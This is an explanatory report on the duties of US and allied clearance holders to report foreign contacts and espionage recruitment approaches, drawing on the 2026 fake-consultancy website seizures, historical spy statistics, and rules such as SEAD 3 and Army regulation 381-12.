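# Duties to Report Foreign Contacts and Recruitment Approaches, and Their Use as a Model for Inducements from AI Systems

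## How people are recruited to spy

Governments generally require people who handle secrets to report certain contacts with foreigners and any attempt to recruit them as spies. In the United States, this duty falls on clearance holders, people the government has judged eligible for access to classified information. A clearance holder describes what happened in a contact report to a security officer, the official or company employee who receives such reports and passes on those that matter. The authorities hope to learn of an approach before the target has given anything away. This arrangement could also be a model for a newer problem, getting people to disclose offers or threats from AI systems.

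"Foreign intelligence entity" is the US term for a foreign organization or person that secretly collects information or recruits agents, and Defense Department rules include international terrorists. A recruitment approach is any step an intelligence service takes to bring someone to work for it, from the first friendly message to an open offer. An inducement is a benefit offered to get someone to do something, and a threat with the same aim is coercion. A recruit is a spy whom someone else approached, while a volunteer offered to spy on their own initiative. This difference matters for reporting duties because a volunteer has received no approach to report.

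### The June 2026 website seizures

On June 10, 2026, the FBI seized 13 internet domains belonging to fake consulting companies and nonprofits. According to a Justice Department press release summarizing the FBI's affidavit, the operators began building the sites in November 2023. They sought current and former clearance holders and other Americans with access to sensitive government information. They advertised for a "Senior Analyst" or an "International Affairs Consultant" on Upwork, Wellfound and other hiring platforms, saying the firms wanted current or former government and military employees to advise unspecified clients. CNN's Lybrand reports in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites* that the affidavit lists seven unnamed people whom the operators recruited this way.

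The work looked harmless at first. Recruits wrote papers for pay on subjects such as US relations with China, Iran, or the Israeli-Palestinian war, which a retired officer might properly do for a real consultancy. Contracts and confidentiality agreements also made the work look legitimate. Then the recruiters began to press for "exclusive" or "insider" material. The security services of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had described the same progression a week earlier in a joint bulletin, and the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* sets out the steps. After a trial report, the recruiter explains that the client needs more privileged information for the next ones. At some point the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging app. Each report earns between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, with more for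 more sensitive content, and the money often comes from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

Those payments helped to expose the scheme. Tucker (2026), in *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China*, reports that investigators identified the sites through targets who came forward. Daniel Wierzbicki, who runs counterintelligence at the FBI's Washington field office, told the Associated Press that these people had found it odd to be paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online payment system. Their reports led to the seizures, but it is less clear that a legal duty prompted them, since Wierzbicki did not mention which of the targets had such a duty.

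The operators denied that any foreign government was involved, and the Chinese embassy called the allegations fabricated. According to Lybrand, the FBI says the operators worked "wittingly or unwittingly" for China. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* that, according to prosecutors, the fake companies persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information. It is unknown whether any of it was classified.

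The covers were not especially good. FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that the supposed staff of one company shared their names with characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*. Photographs of other staff were AI-generated or showed real people who knew nothing about it. Such sites are cheap to set up, so there are probably more than these 13. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) describes four more advisory firms that operate similarly, all with sites made using the same AI website builder. One listed a British charity number that belongs to an unrelated charity, and telephone numbers that regulators reserve for film and television. The think tank infers that Beijing is probably carrying on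 as before, but concedes that nothing firmly connects the four sites to Chinese intelligence. The timing also weakens the inference. The sites were registered in March, May and June 2026, so some already existed when the FBI acted, and they are weak evidence of how the operators responded to the seizures.

### Spotting, assessing, developing and asking

Accounts of spying usually divide recruitment into four stages. An intelligence service spots a person with access to something it wants, then assesses what that person knows, needs and might be willing to do. It develops a relationship with them and eventually asks for secrets. The stages can overlap, and the target sees only some of them.

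Spotting once required recruiters to search for potential spies, but a job advertisement brings candidates to them. FDD (2025) reports that Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who also went by Dickson Yeo, created a fake consulting company in 2018 and advertised on LinkedIn and elsewhere. He collected more than 400 resumes, over 90 percent of them from military and government personnel with security clearances, and passed them to Chinese intelligence officers. The Five Eyes bulletin says that recruiters now rank the resumes they receive by how likely each applicant is to have sensitive access. At this stage, the applicants have only applied for a job, which a security officer would not normally hear about.

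The recruiter may then assess the applicant in an online interview. They may ask about the applicant's contacts in government or, if the applicant serves in the military, about their unit, home base or ship. The recruiter also learns from the trial report how much the applicant knows and how well they write, and presumably whether they will take money from a firm they know almost nothing about.

In online recruitment, the development stage is largely routine, as the recruit gets used to receiving assignments and payments. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes how recruiters began this process with reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. A man calling himself William Harrison, of a Singapore consultancy, offered $300 an article plus "unlimited bonuses" for quality. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his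 profile showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. A second firm sent the reporters a document link resembling those that Chinese state-backed hackers had used before, so such an approach may also be an attempt to get into the target's computer.

Developing a source in person can take longer and look nothing like a job. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study of 209 American offenders for the Defense Department's personnel-security research center, describes the case of Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army lieutenant colonel who worked as a contractor at US Pacific Command. In 2011, at 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference in Hawaii, and they became lovers. She asked him for help with her research, and he began taking classified documents home to answer her questions. The press called it a honey trap, but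 prosecutors never charged or named the woman, and the public account does not establish whether she worked for anyone. Bishop had to disclose his contacts with foreign nationals, and he listed her on the form but changed her name to a man's.

The last step is the request for secrets. In classic recruitment, an officer eventually makes an open proposal, and the target knows what it is. Online, the recruiter may never make one. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service, in its part of the Government of Canada page, says recruiters may hide their true affiliation so that the target can plausibly deny knowing it. The supposed client then asks for a little more information each time. Some attempts are more direct. A man who claimed to be a Singaporean business consultant offered $10,000 to a staff member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party for information about the committee's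 work. But if the requests grow slowly enough, a target may never notice an approach, and a duty to report approaches will not help much with someone who believes they are moonlighting for a consultancy. A duty to report suspicious circumstances, such as a payment from a stranger's account, is more likely to work.

The recruiter can also be a fellow citizen. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, an American graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, in 1983. The following year Velazquez became friends with Ana Montes, another student there, and according to Herbig she spotted, assessed and recruited her. In 1985 the two traveled to Cuba on false passports for training. Montes later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and reported to Havana for 17 years.

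Velazquez joined the US government only in 1989, six years after she became an agent. Similarly, a Cuban official recruited Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, then directed Kendall to look for work in Washington that would give him access to secrets. He found it at the State Department. Clearance holders have a duty to report recruitment approaches, but that duty does not apply to people without a clearance. By the time it applied to Velazquez and Kendall Myers, they were already spies and had strong reason not to report their recruitment.

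### Why people agree

Herbig's study is the best available evidence on spies' motives, but its findings are uncertain. Her coders inferred each offender's motives from published material such as court records, press accounts and books, without interviews, and she calls their judgments subjective. People who have been caught also tend to describe their own motives in a flattering way.

Among the 67 offenders who began offending between 1990 and 2015, money was the only or main motive for 37 percent. Divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, accounted for 35 percent. Disgruntlement, usually over treatment at work, accounted for 15 percent, and ingratiation, roughly the wish to help or please another person, for 10 percent. In the 1980s, money was the main motive for 63 percent of those who started, and divided loyalties for only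 18 percent. Many of the 1980s offenders were young enlisted servicemen who hoped to sell something.

Coercion was rarely a motive for spying. It was the main motive for five of the 68 people who began between 1947 and 1979 and for nobody who began later, although it was a lesser motive in a handful of cases. These figures may understate how often foreign services try coercion, because people who are blackmailed may be more likely than others to go to the authorities, and so never become offenders. Still, the known spies mostly acted for something they wanted, so a rule that required people to report threats but not offers would miss most of what motivated them.

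Of the 50 people in the 1990–2015 group whose payment is known, 34 received nothing. Nine received between $10,000 and $99,999, and three received more. None received a million dollars or more, whereas three people in the earliest group and one in the 1980s group did. These low payments do not mean that money hardly matters, because across all the periods the authorities stopped about half of the unpaid offenders before they could deliver anything. Another quarter acted out of conviction and did not ask for payment.

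### How known American spies began

Herbig's data allow a rough estimate of how many spies start after a foreign service approaches them, which is the figure most relevant to a duty to report approaches.

The 209 people in the study are American citizens whose espionage or attempted espionage became public by 2015. Most were convicted. The study also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, if there was clear evidence against them. Herbig grouped them by when they began spying rather than when they were arrested, to compare the early Cold War, the 1980s and the period since 1990. Because the numbers were small, she used only simple counts and percentages. It is not known whether two of the people volunteered, so the figures on volunteering cover the other 207.

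| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose way of starting is known | 67 | 74 | 66 |
| Volunteers | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruits | 33 | 27 | 27 |
| Recruiter was a foreign intelligence service | 26 | 15 | 16 |
| Recruiter was a friend | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Recruiter was a relative | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Foreign-service recruits as a share of the group | 39% | 20% | 24% |

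Volunteers outnumber recruits in every period, narrowly in the early Cold War and clearly since. The share recruited by foreign intelligence services fell in the 1980s partly because of the young servicemen, most of whom approached a potential buyer themselves. They often failed, and the authorities intercepted 39 percent of all offenders that decade before they passed anything. But foreign services also recruited fewer people, 15 compared with 26 in the previous three decades. That number has hardly changed since 1990.

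Some people are harder to classify as recruits or volunteers than the table suggests. Robert Hoffman, a Navy submarine specialist who had just retired, received a letter from a "Vladimir" in Russia that invited him to provide technical help for good pay. He agreed within hours. The letter was from the FBI, which had been watching him since he boasted online about a trip to Belarus. Herbig writes that Hoffman volunteered his help, which is fair, but the FBI had approached him first. The applicants of 2026 are also hard to classify. They made the first contact, but they were replying to an advertisement designed to attract them. It seems more useful to call them recruits, since the advertisement was itself an approach.

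The study also found that long spying careers became less common. In the early Cold War group, 37 percent spied for five years or more, compared with 26 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 18 percent of those who began from 1990 on. Herbig finds this trend heartening for counterespionage. Part of the decline may be an artifact, because the study probably misses some recent long careers that had not ended. Someone who began in 2010 and was still spying undetected in 2015 could not appear in it, whereas someone who began in 1975 had 40 years in which to be discovered. The case against Velazquez, who started in 1983, became public only in 2013.

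### What the figures mean for a duty to report approaches

About a quarter of the recent known offenders (16 of 66) started in the way that a duty to report foreign approaches is mainly designed to catch. The 39 volunteers had no approach to report. A volunteer's own contact with a foreign embassy may well be reportable on paper, but someone who phones an embassy to sell secrets is not going to tell a security officer about the call.

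The one-quarter figure could overstate or understate the duty's reach. Of the 67 people in the recent group, 29 held no clearance when they began, so any foreign-service recruits among them had no clearance holder's duty to break, which lowers the figure. The figure could also be too low, because a friend who recruits may be working for a foreign service, as Velazquez was, and some of the 11 people recruited by a friend or relative could have reported the approach if they had been willing to turn in someone close to them. Only 78 percent of the recent group committed classic espionage, meaning the passing of national defense secrets to a foreign government. The others include people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, for whom recruitment is often irrelevant. Even if all 16 foreign-service recruits were classic spies, they would make up only about 31 percent of the classic cases,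 and none of these adjustments makes approaches by foreign services the usual way people start spying.

Differences in which spies get caught may skew the data more seriously. Herbig notes that the FBI watches the entrances of the embassies that spies are most likely to visit and tries to tap the embassies' telephones. An amateur who walks into one has a fair chance of being caught and appearing in her study, probably a higher chance than a recruit whom a competent service has trained in secret communication. If so, the true share of spies recruited by foreign intelligence services is higher than the known share, though nobody can say by how much.

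The study also leaves out people who refused an approach or reported it, because it includes only those who spied, tried to or meant to. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* puts the number of recruitment advertisements in the thousands, and the affidavit behind the June 2026 seizures lists seven recruits. These figures cover different sets of cases, so their ratio would be meaningless, but they suggest that much recruitment activity never appears in a list of offenders.

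This omission limits what one can infer from the quarter about whether the duty works. Suppose, for illustration, that since 1990 reporting had stopped half of the people who would otherwise have spied for a foreign service that approached them. Without the duty, there would have been 32 such recruits instead of 16, in a group of 82 instead of 66, and their share would have been 39 percent. A low share could therefore mean either that the duty prevented a great deal of espionage or that it prevented none and foreign services approached few Americans with much to offer. Telling these possibilities apart requires a count of approaches, including those that ended in a refusal or a report.

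Herbig's figures also stop in 2015, before Yeo placed his advertisements and before the 13 sites existed. Intelligence officers once had to cultivate targets one at a time, but they can now advertise a job and receive several hundred resumes. People recruited by foreign intelligence services may well make up a larger part of the next group of offenders than of the last. If so, a duty to report approaches would cover a larger share of cases than Herbig's figures suggest.

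## What clearance holders must report, and to whom

Someone who answers a fake job advertisement must report it only if a rule covers the contact. American rules have defined reportable contacts by what the other person does, such as asking for secrets (a conduct-based trigger), or by who the other person is, usually their nationality or ties to an intelligence service (an identity-based trigger). Conduct-based triggers tend to miss the early stages of a recruitment, when nobody has asked for anything improper. Identity-based triggers can cover those stages, but they also cover many innocent friendships, and they fail when recruiters hide who they are.

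### From Soviet-bloc nationals to anyone

The presidential directive *Reporting Hostile Contacts and Security Awareness* (NSDD 197, 1985) used both triggers. It required every federal department and agency to set up procedures for employees to report certain contacts, and it did not limit the duty to employees with clearances.

The conduct-based part covered contacts with people of any nationality, on or off duty. Employees had to report a contact if someone sought illegal or unauthorized access to classified or otherwise sensitive information, or if they were concerned that a foreign entity might be trying to exploit them. The second condition could apply before anyone sought such information, but only if the employee was already concerned.

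The identity-based part covered any contact with nationals of the Soviet Union, the Soviet bloc, and other countries or political entities that an agency chose in coordination with the FBI. Employees did not have to judge whether a contact was suspicious, so even a chat with a Bulgarian tourist had to be reported. The security officer then decided which contacts mattered, partly by the country involved. Agencies had to pass on a report if it indicated an attempt to get protected information, a reasonable potential for one, or the possibility of continued contact. Reports from employees in the United States went to the FBI, and those from employees overseas went to the CIA. The same directive told agencies not to intrude on employees' privacy or freedom of association, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that covered every conversation with citizens of a dozen countries.

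By 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed. The next directive, PDD/NSC-12, kept the conduct-based trigger almost word for word, according to an agency summary, the White House's *Security Awareness and Reporting of Foreign Contacts* (1993). The summary lists no countries, but it requires contractors to report contacts between their cleared employees and known or suspected intelligence officers from any country. The contact's identity therefore still mattered, but because of ties to an intelligence service rather than nationality.

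The summary also gives a reason to rely on employees' own suspicions. It explains that recruitment approaches almost never come out of the blue, and that by the time a service asks someone to work for it, that person probably knows something dubious is going on. That may have been a fair description of an officer cultivating an official over many lunches, but it fits the fake consultancies of 2026 less well, because their recruits could write several papers without suspecting who the client was.

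Some agencies also kept nationality as a trigger in their own rules. The State Department's *Counterintelligence* (2001) combined the two triggers. Besides the contacts in the 1993 directive, employees had to report a first contact with a national of a country where the department rated the intelligence threat as critical, but only if the person sought recurring contact or a close personal association that went beyond ordinary courtesy. This seems a sensible compromise, because it covers the development stage of a recruitment without making employees report every exchange with a shopkeeper. Employees generally had one business day to report.

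Diplomats nonetheless found the system confusing. In The Foreign Service Journal (2005), their professional association, AFSA, hoped that new guidance would simplify the requirements and argued that employees are entitled to know the rules and the penalties for breaking them. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2007) criticized the department for still having two sets of contact rules. Human Resources was responsible for the rules on intimate relationships and cohabitation, while Diplomatic Security was responsible for those on contacts of counterintelligence concern. Each set had its own criteria and reporting channel, so an employee whose new partner asked odd questions about work might have had to report the same person twice.

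### Security Executive Agent Directive 3

The main rule today is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), usually called SEAD 3. It sets common reporting requirements for the whole government. The director signed it in December 2016, and it took effect on June 12, 2017.

SEAD 3 covers people who work for or on behalf of the executive branch and who either have access to classified information or hold a "sensitive position," meaning one whose occupant could seriously harm national security even without such access. This includes contractors, consultants, grantees, people with access who work for state governments or private bodies, and congressional and court staff whom the executive branch has cleared. The president, vice president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices, other federal judges appointed by the president, and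 governors are exempt. Because the definition refers to people who perform work, it appears to leave out retirees who have given up their access, although the fake consultancies of 2026 also sought them.

For everyone it covers, SEAD 3 makes three kinds of unofficial contact reportable:

- contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, however brief
- a continuing association with a known foreign national that involves bonds of affection, personal obligation or intimate contact
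- any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information

The rules on foreign contacts contain no list of hostile countries, so a Canadian friend counts as much as a Russian one. A foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a US national. Jones points out in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3* that this includes a colleague with a green card. Limited or casual public contact is exempt, and after the first report, the clearance holder must provide an update only if the relationship changes significantly. Each agency sets its own rules for contacts that are part of someone's official duties.

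In 1985, the prospect of continued contact was a reason for an agency to pass a report on to the FBI. SEAD 3 now requires clearance holders to report continuing relationships even if nothing seems wrong.

SEAD 3 also has a conduct-based trigger, which is easy to overlook because it appears only in the lists of extra items for particular levels of access. Clearance holders must report attempts to obtain classified information, or other information that the law specifically protects, by elicitation (drawing information out of someone in what seems like ordinary conversation), exploitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement. The item is in the lists for both Secret and Top Secret access, so in practice it applies at every level. But it is narrower than the 1993 version, which also covered "otherwise sensitive information" and the employee's own concern about becoming a target. A recruiter who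 offers money for a paper drawn from public sources has not yet triggered this duty. The older duty can remain in agency rules, since SEAD 3 cites PDD/NSC-12 among its authorities and lets agency heads add requirements.

The other extra items mostly concern vulnerability rather than contact. People with Confidential or Secret access must report foreign citizenship, foreign passports, arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, and reporters who seek classified information. People with Top Secret access must also report foreign bank accounts and property, involvement in foreign business, marriage, cohabitants, a foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. A single payment from one of the fake consultancies would normally fall below that threshold, but someone with a Top Secret clearance might have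 to report the work itself as involvement in a foreign business if they knew the business was foreign.

SEAD 3 requires people to report before they take part in a reportable activity or else as soon as possible after it begins. It sets no deadline in days for reporting a contact. Jones notes that nearly every clearance blog gives a deadline of five business days, but that deadline applies to changes in a foreign travel itinerary. Agencies can set their own limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* gives the commission's clearance holders five days from the event to report everything except travel.

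Clearance holders report to the agency that sponsors their clearance. A report of an attempted enticement must give, where known, the dates, names, method of contact, electronic address and type of information the other person wanted. Anyone reporting contact with a suspected intelligence entity must also estimate how likely further contact is. Clearance holders who fail to report can lose their eligibility for access.

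Reporting to the wrong person does not satisfy the duty to report. Jones describes a case that a Defense Department appeal board decided in September 2024. In 2018, a contractor's employee had told his company in California about his relationship with a foreign woman, and that December he ended it on an FBI agent's recommendation. He later flew across the country to see her, and the relationship resumed. The board held that his reports to the California company did not satisfy his duty to tell his new employer in Virginia, and that the FBI was not his employer either. It upheld the denial of his clearance, partly for this reason. The board also thought that restarting the relationship was plainly a "significant change," which gives some indication of what that phrase covers.

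### "Personal information" and other vague terms

The requirement to report any exchange of personal information drew criticism because SEAD 3 does not define the term. In ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019), the clearance lawyer Sean Bigley listed everyday activities it might cover, such as paying a foreign shop by credit card, swapping business cards or talking about one's family with other guests on a cruise. He asked how diplomats could comply, and whether so many reports would make it harder to spot the few contacts that pose a real risk.

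Bigley also objected that SEAD 3 did not match the SF-86, the clearance application form. The form covers "close and/or continuing contact" over the past seven years with a foreign national to whom the applicant or the applicant's partner is bound by "affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation." SEAD 3 omits influence and common interests, and the form does not mention personal information. A clearance holder who plays chess online every week with a foreign national may share a common interest with that person but no bond of affection or obligation, and so might have to list them on the form without ever having had to file a contact report. Bigley contrasted this mismatch with the special forms of some intelligence agencies, which require employees to report even passive social media connections with foreigners. He thought that requirement was arguably overkill but at least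 clear.

The official answer came in August 2021, in a letter to contractors from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees companies that do classified work for the Defense Department. DCSA's *The NISPOM Rule* describes the letter as clarification and guidance on reportable activities. Exum and McEllen, in *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*, a set of training slides for contractors, reproduce its test. An exchange of personal information is reportable only if all three of these conditions hold:

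- The clearance holder knows the foreign national's name and nationality.
- The clearance holder has given information that the public could not be expected to have, and that they would not willingly make public.
- The contact recurs, or the clearance holder expects it to.

Most of Bigley's examples therefore need not be reported, since a card payment happens only once and a business card is meant for strangers. But the letter binds only contractors under the Defense Department, which revised it in May 2024, and other agencies have set their own rules. Jones reports that the State Department does not require a report when a contact involves only an exchange of personal information. A diplomat and a defense engineer could therefore have identical friendships with the same person, and only the engineer would have to report it.

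The letter does not resolve the mismatch with the SF-86, and both duties apply. Someone who answered the form completely in 2023 may still have to file a contact report in 2026. "Personal obligation" is also open to interpretation. It could mean only a debt between friends, or it could include a paid freelancer's duty to a client. The broader reading would matter a good deal for fake consultancies.

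Agencies were also slow to implement SEAD 3, which gave them 180 days from its signature to do so. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) reported that the Department of Agriculture had developed no separate guidance and was still preparing "rules of behavior" for its employees overseas. The US Agency for Global Media was still reviewing the requirements five years after they took effect.

### The Defense Department and the Army

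The Department of Defense's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting* (2011), directive 5240.06, applies to all military personnel, active and reserve, and to all the department's civilian employees, with or without a clearance. It lists things that people might notice, rather than relationships.

Several items on its list of foreign intelligence indicators closely fit a recruitment approach. Personnel must report contact with anyone they know or suspect to be associated with a foreign intelligence service, and attempts by unauthorized people to get classified or sensitive information. They must also report requests for department information that they find suspicious, including those made over social media, and attempts to place personnel or contractors "under obligation through special treatment, favors, gifts, or money." That last item could apply well before anyone asks for a secret,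 whatever the giver's nationality.

Under the directive, failure to report some items is punishable by itself, while failure to report others cannot be the only basis for punishment. Of the 24 foreign intelligence items, the first 22 are in the first group, and the last two, odd foreign trips and unexplained wealth, are exceptions. The only exception among the 10 terrorism items is repeated visits to terrorist websites. Of the 19 computer network items, the last nine are exceptions. The exceptions are generally ambiguous signs that an honest colleague could notice without becoming suspicious.

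The division is not entirely clear. The exceptions in the computer list include "social engineering" and "electronic elicitation," which describe most online recruitment, but the punishable items in the foreign intelligence list include a suspicious request over the internet. A sailor who ignored a probing message on LinkedIn could plausibly fall under either list.

Military personnel who fail to report can be punished under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice for violating a regulation, while civilians face ordinary workplace discipline. Missing the annual training does not excuse a failure to report. The secrecy researcher Aftergood (2011), in *Defense Employees Told to Report Suspicious Activities*, wrote that the directive "effectively deputizes millions" of employees as counterintelligence agents or informants. That concern is fair for the requirements to report coworkers'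 behavior, but weaker for approaches to the employee personally, because the employee is the target and often the only witness.

Reports go to the organization's counterintelligence staff or to the investigative service that supports it. If neither is available, personnel must tell their security officer, supervisor or commander without delay, who must pass the report on within 72 hours. The department has amended the directive since 2011, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2020) lists a third change, dated August 31, 2020, as the current version. The Army's newer regulation repeats the directive's distinction between punishable and other failures to report, so the amendments seem to have left it unchanged.

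That regulation, the Department of the Army's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting* (2025), or AR 381-12, took effect on July 13, 2025. It requires soldiers, Army civilians and employees of Army contractors to report within 24 hours. They should go to an Army counterintelligence office. If they cannot, they should use an online tip line or call 1-800-CALL-SPY, leaving only enough information for an agent to contact them. If no counterintelligence support is available, they have the same 24 hours to tell a security officer, supervisor or commander, who must refer the matter within 48 hours. Deliberately false reports and attempts to stop someone else from reporting are also punishable. A person whose report helps to stop espionage may be eligible for a reward.

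The Army's list of reportable incidents includes approaches like those made by the fake consultancies. Soldiers must report anyone who offers "financial enticement or employment" connected with publications such as white papers or consulting, if the work derives from national defense information or critical technology fields. The duty therefore applies even if no one has asked for secrets and the soldier doesn't know who is paying.

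A contact is any communication directed at an individual, whether or not the individual asked for it. Mass media and other messages aimed at nobody in particular don't count. On that reading, an applicant has a contact to report when a recruiter replies to the application, but not when they only see the job advertisement.

The Army regulation also directs personnel not to treat race, ethnicity, national origin or religion as grounds for suspicion. This is almost the reverse of the 1985 rule, under which a person's nationality alone could make a conversation reportable. A soldier with a clearance must now follow both approaches. SEAD 3 requires the soldier to report a close friend because the friend is foreign, and the Army regulation requires the soldier to report a stranger's behavior regardless of the stranger's origin.

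### The rule for contractors

A rule in the Federal Register (2020) turned the government's security manual for contractors into a regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, and incorporated SEAD 3. The rule took effect in February 2021, and contractors had until August 2021 to apply most of it. Those working for the Defense Department had until August 2022 to start reporting personal foreign travel.

Under the contractor rule, *Reporting requirements* (eCFR, text as of July 15, 2026), employees report to their facility security officer, the company's own security official. The company then has its own reporting duties, which are mainly triggered by conduct. It must tell the responsible government agency about efforts by anyone, "regardless of nationality," to get illegal access to classified information or to elicit information from a cleared employee. It must also report any contact which suggests that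 a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit an employee. Because this duty depends on what the contact suggests, rather than on whether the employee was concerned, as under the 1985 directive, it is harder for someone to excuse silence by saying that they never worried.

If a company learns of actual, probable or possible espionage at one of its sites, it must also promptly send a written report to the nearest FBI field office. It must not report rumor or innuendo about its employees. Court decisions going back to 1967 protect it from defamation suits over reports the rule requires.

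The rules differ most in who has the duty and how long they have to act.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline for a contact | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAD 3 | People with classified access or a sensitive position | As soon as possible | Agency that sponsors the clearance |
| NRC's version of SEAD 3 | People with NRC clearances | Five days | NRC personnel security branch |
| Defense directive 5240.06 | All military and civilian personnel | No number of days | Counterintelligence staff |
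| Army regulation 381-12 | Soldiers, Army civilians and contractor employees | 24 hours | Army counterintelligence office |
| 32 CFR Part 117 | Cleared contractor employees and their companies | As in SEAD 3 for employees; "promptly" for reports to the FBI | Facility security officer |

### A conference acquaintance who offers paid work

Exum and McEllen reproduce a sequence of questions that DCSA published to help contractors' employees decide whether to report a relationship. To see how the questions work, suppose that an engineer with a Secret clearance meets a market analyst from Singapore at a trade conference. They talk about the industry and exchange business cards. The analyst messages her every week or two for the next three months, then offers her $1,500 to write a short paper on trends in military procurement.

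The first question is whether she knows or suspects that he is associated with a foreign intelligence entity. After the conference she has no reason to think so, although the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's briefing *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* warns that an intelligence service may target someone by arranging for them to meet a person with shared interests at a conference. The next three questions, about marriage, cohabitation and adoption, do not apply. The fifth is whether he is a US citizen, and he is not. The sixth is whether they have a continuing relationship that involves affection, intimacy or personal obligation, which they do not after one conversation.

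The seventh question is the three-part test for personal information. She knows his name and nationality, but she has given him only a business card and does not expect to hear from him again. The eighth asks about foreign roommates, and she has nothing to report.

The weekly messages change one of these answers, because the contact now recurs. Whether the engineer must report it then depends on what she has told him. She still need not report the exchange if they discuss only trade news, but she must if she has mentioned her debts or where her children go to school. She may not notice when she starts sharing such details, and a skilled recruiter would try to draw them out, since recruiters want to learn about debts and family worries during assessment.

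In some ways the sequence of questions works less well once he offers her paid work, even though the offer should make the case clearer. DCSA's wording excludes information that people exchange in commercial transactions and professional interactions. She could reasonably think that this covers her résumé and bank details, though sending them to him would reveal a good deal about her. It is also unclear whether a contract creates a "personal obligation". The first question is the most likely to help. If she is now unsure about him, answering "I don't know" leads to a conversation with her facility security officer. But if she sees the offer as simple good luck, she can answer no to every question and report nothing.

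She may still have a duty to report, because DCSA's sequence does not replace the rules behind it. Under the contractor rule, the company must report any contact that suggests a foreign service is trying to exploit an employee. A stranger in another country offering money for an easy paper arguably suggests that. If he asks for something classified, SEAD 3's conduct-based item also applies. A soldier in her position would probably have to report the offer within 24 hours, because the Army's rule explicitly mentions paid consulting.

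If the analyst is American, or says he is, the sequence ends at the fifth question with the instruction not to report the contact or relationship. A clearance holder who relied on the sequence alone would report an American recruiter like Marta Velazquez only if they already suspected a tie to foreign intelligence. The three-part test has a similar weakness because it requires the clearance holder to know the other person's name and nationality, and recruiters with invented identities provide neither.

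These failures all involve the identity-based rules. They suggest that someone who gets an unusual offer should start with the conduct-based rules. The question sequence should be used for friendships and romances, which it handles fairly well.

### Australia's Contact Reporting Scheme

Australia's test is shorter. Under its Contact Reporting Scheme, government personnel report contacts that seem suspicious, ongoing, unusual or persistent ("SOUP"). The scheme mainly covers official and social contact with foreign officials and other foreign nationals, but it also covers contact with people of any nationality who seek information they have no need to know. Reports go through the agency's security staff to the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic security service.

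In the engineer's case, the messages would probably be reportable as "ongoing" before anyone mentioned money, regardless of what she had said about her children. The Australian test is easier to remember than SEAD 3 and depends less on what the recruiter discloses, but all four words require judgment. A clearance holder who finds the attention flattering may not think it unusual, and a rule this general would make it hard to show that they should have.

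## Why a target reports, stays silent or accepts

Someone who recognizes a recruitment approach and knows they must report it still has to decide whether to do so. Reporting can end a friendship, lead to an awkward interview and cause some worry about one's clearance, while staying silent usually has no consequences. A simple model illustrates how a duty to report might change that decision and how that change affects the recruiter. Its numbers are hypothetical, so the direction of each result matters more than its size.

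### The target's choice

Suppose the target can accept the offer, refuse it silently, or refuse it and report it:

- Accepting is worth *b − pF*, the benefit less the chance that the authorities catch the target times the penalty for spying.
- Refusing silently is worth *−qS*, where *q* is the chance that the authorities discover the silence and *S* is the sanction for it.
- Reporting is worth *R − c*, any reward or relief less the cost of reporting.

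The benefit can be non-monetary, such as the satisfaction of helping another country or pleasing a lover. *R* may be a cash reward, but for most people it is probably relief at handing the problem to someone else.

Reporting is better than silent refusal if *R + qS > c*, and better than accepting if *R + pF > b + c*. The sanction for silence, *S*, is not in the second condition, so increasing it cannot make reporting more attractive than spying. A harsher sanction mainly affects people who would have refused anyway, by leading some of them to report.

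For example, suppose *p* is 0.2, *F* is 50, *q* is 0.1 and *R* is 1, and the government triples *S* from 10 to 30. The three engineers in the table differ only in what they would gain by accepting and how much they dread reporting.

| Engineer | *b* | *c* | Accept | Report | Silence, *S* = 10 | Silence, *S* = 30 | Best choice as *S* rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 5 | 3 | −5 | −2 | −1 | −3 | Silence, then reporting |
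| In debt | 14 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −1 | −3 | Accepting both times |
| Anxious | 8 | 6 | −2 | −5 | −1 | −3 | Silence, then accepting |

After the government raises the penalty for failing to report an approach, the comfortable engineer, who never wanted the money, reports it as intended. The engineer in debt accepts the offer, as before. The anxious engineer used to refuse and say nothing. The higher penalty makes refusing silently worse but does not make reporting less frightening, so accepting is now this engineer's best option.

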